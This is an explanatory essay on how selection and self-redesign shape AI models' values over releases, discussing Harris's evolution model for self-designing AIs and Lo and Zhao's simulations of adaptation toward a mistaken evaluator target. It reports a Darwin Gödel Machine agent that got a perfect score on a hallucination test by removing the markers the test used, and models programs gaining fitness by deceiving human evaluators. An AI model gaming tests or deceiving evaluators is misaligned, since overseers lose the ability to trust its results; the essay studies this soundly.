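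A trait has an advantage this large only if it makes a large and visible difference to whoever decides which models to keep. A model that openly sabotaged its users' work would lose most of those users within a single release, but one that behaved differently only in rare situations that nobody tests might have an advantage of a fraction of a percent, or none. A handful of rounds can therefore remove obvious bad behaviour while leaving the mix of less visible values almost unchanged. Lo and Zhao's contest between compliant and disguised lineages followed the same pattern.

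Chance also matters more here than in a large population, because only a few companies build the leading models. In the Moran process with ten individuals, a 5% advantage hardly changed a newcomer's chance of taking over. Values can also spread because of a model's other traits. If one company's models write the best code, those models will spread, and so will their values, whatever they are. A trait becoming more common over five releases is therefore only weak evidence that competition favours the trait itself.

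### Payoffs that change within a few releases

The table assumes that the advantage stays the same in every round, but changes in policy and law may alter it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company requires as its models become more capable. In February 2026, a new version dropped the company's pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, which makes it easier for a model with weak safeguards to get a successor. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of frontier models and takes effect in January 2027, may make this harder for some developers.

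The two changes are about ten months apart, which is roughly five rounds at the pace of Anthropic's recent releases and less than one at the pace of OpenAI's major versions. Neither necessarily reverses a given trait's advantage, and a preference for models that follow instructions would probably survive both. But anyone whose forecast depends on ten rounds has to explain why the advantage would survive several changes of this kind. Weaker selection makes the problem worse because it takes more rounds. Even with a round every two months, the 600 to 2,200 generations that Lo and Zhao's simulated populations needed after human control ended would take 100 to 370 years.

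### When models design their successors

The main objection to these counts is that developers don't have to wait for blind selection. They can see what works and build it into the next model, increasingly with help from AI systems. A company can give a trait to every model it makes in a single release. The table therefore gives the time selection needs when acting alone, and redesign can be much faster.

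*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models the extreme case in which AI programs design their own successors. It places all possible programs on an endlessly branching tree. Each program proposes successors further along the tree, so the population never returns to an earlier program. A biological population can return to an earlier state because mutations are small, random and roughly reversible. In the model, humans control only each program's fitness, which is how much computing power its successors get.

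Harris starts from the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of any trait changes between generations. Applied to fitness, it divides the change in a population's average fitness from one generation to the next into two parts:

change in average fitness = (variance of fitness) / (average fitness) + (average gain of successors over their parents)

The first part is the effect of selection and can't be negative. The second is the effect of mutation or design, with each parent counted in proportion to how many successors it gets. Suppose half the programs have a fitness of 1 and the other half 1.2. The variance is 0.01 and the average is 1.1, so selection raises average fitness by about 0.009 per generation. If successors are 0.05 fitter than their parents on average, design adds more than five times as much as selection. If they are 0.05 less fit, average fitness falls despite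 selection.

Fitness therefore need not rise. In Harris's simplest example, each program designs exactly one successor. There are then no competing programs to select among, and fitness can follow any path, including a steady decline to zero. He admits that it seems odd for an intelligent program to design worse successors, but a temporary loss may be necessary to reach a better design later.

A program's long-run success depends on how well its whole line of descendants does. Harris measures this with the lineage exponent, the long-run geometric mean of the descendants' average fitness. Suppose program A has a fitness of 1.2 and only copies itself. Program B has a fitness of 1, but each of its successors is 0.1 fitter than the one before. B's line is smaller than A's for the first five generations and overtakes it in the sixth. An observer who had seen only five releases would have wrongly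 picked A as the long-run winner.

Harris then looks for conditions under which fitness does reach its maximum. His main theorem assumes that fitness is bounded and that every program has at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only more locked copies, so the population never loses a good design. Under these conditions, average fitness converges to the highest fitness that reachable programs have or approach.

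The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and convergence can take arbitrarily long. In another of Harris's examples, the best program in existence has a fitness of 1/2 at the start, then 2/3, then 3/4, and so on towards 1. The population's average fitness can't exceed that of its best program, so the average takes at least 98 generations to reach 0.99 and at least 998 to reach 0.999. More generally, if the best design is a thousand redesigns away, the population needs at least a thousand generations to reach it, plus the time for it to spread.

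The theorem is also about fitness, not values. Harris points out that the population keeps moving to new programs even after fitness has converged. Two programs with equal fitness may behave very differently in ways that don't affect how much computing power they get, and the theorem doesn't determine which of them the population ends up with.

The outcome is different for values that do affect fitness. Harris considers programs whose fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving human evaluators. If the two parts evolve independently and the conditions of the main theorem hold, both converge to their maximum. Again, the result gives no estimate of how long this takes, and a trade-off between capability and deception could change it. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgment. This would remove the reward for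 deceiving people, though programs could still exploit flaws in the tests.

The model leaves out communication between programs, strategic behaviour, and the merging of different codebases. Leaving out merging matters for timing because Boudry and Friederich expect AI developers to borrow heavily from each other.

### Fast adaptation to the wrong target

Lo and Zhao (2026) do calculate speeds in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*. In each generation of their model, the environment is in one of two states, and each individual picks one of two actions. One action succeeds in the first state and the other in the second, and individuals who pick wrongly leave no offspring. A lineage that always picks the same action eventually dies out. The fastest-growing lineage picks each action with the same frequency as the state in which that action succeeds.

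Suppose that the first state used to occur 40% of the time and now occurs 60% of the time. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the way that suits the new environment, and the rest still follow the old pattern. If p is the new probability of the first state and f is the share of the population that picks the matching action, the growth lost per generation is

R = p·ln(p/f) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

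Lo and Zhao call this growth regret. It starts at about 0.081, and they measure how long it takes to shrink under three kinds of evolution. Darwinian evolution relies on selection alone. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn, closing 10% of the remaining gap in behaviour each generation, and their offspring inherit the improvement. In agent-directed evolution, individuals first generate one or more variants of themselves, each closing a random fraction of the gap, up to half. An evaluator picks the best variant, and learning then improves it further. The table gives the average number of generations each kind of evolution took in 200,000 simulations.

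| Regret remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

The log-odds formula explains the Darwinian figures. The well-adapted lineage has an advantage of 0.081 per generation. Regret falls to about 1% when this lineage reaches 90% of the population, which takes 141 generations by the formula and 145 in the simulations. Making the well-adapted individuals ten times rarer at the start would add about 28 generations, but it would make little difference under the other two mechanisms, because everyone else can learn the new behaviour rather than being replaced by a rare lineage.

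Real AI development can reach six generations, so the reply succeeds on speed. But the exact figures depend on the learning rate, which Lo and Zhao chose for illustration. In this example, Lamarckian evolution has a higher long-run rate than Darwinian evolution only if learning closes more than about 8% of the gap per generation. Lo and Zhao also assume that every variant moves in the right direction and that the evaluator can recognise the best one, but developers who want a model with good values can't take either for granted.

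Lo and Zhao therefore also study an evaluator with the wrong target. The redesigned lineage then reaches that target just as fast through search and learning, and generating more variants only gets it there sooner. By the evaluator's own standard, everything appears to be going well. Selection still favours the few individuals who already behave correctly, but their advantage is smaller when the wrong target is closer to the right one.

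Suppose the evaluator in the example aims for 55% instead of 60%. The redesigned lineage gets nine-tenths of the way to 55% in about six generations. The correct lineage then has an advantage of only 0.005 per generation, so it needs roughly 1,800 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population. For nearly all of that time, the population's behaviour reflects the evaluator's target, not the equilibrium that selection would eventually produce.

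Lo and Zhao mention a real case of a system reaching the wrong target. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, AI agents modify their own code and keep the versions that score well. One agent achieved a perfect score on a test for hallucinated tool use (claiming to have used a tool when it hadn't) by removing the markers that the test relied on to detect the problem.

Lo and Zhao present the evaluator's error as a danger because selection in their model favours the behaviour people want. But if Hendrycks is right that selection favours selfish systems, the same delay would benefit people. Developers who aimed for helpful behaviour could hold the population near that target for a long time, provided they could measure helpfulness and kept control over which models get successors.
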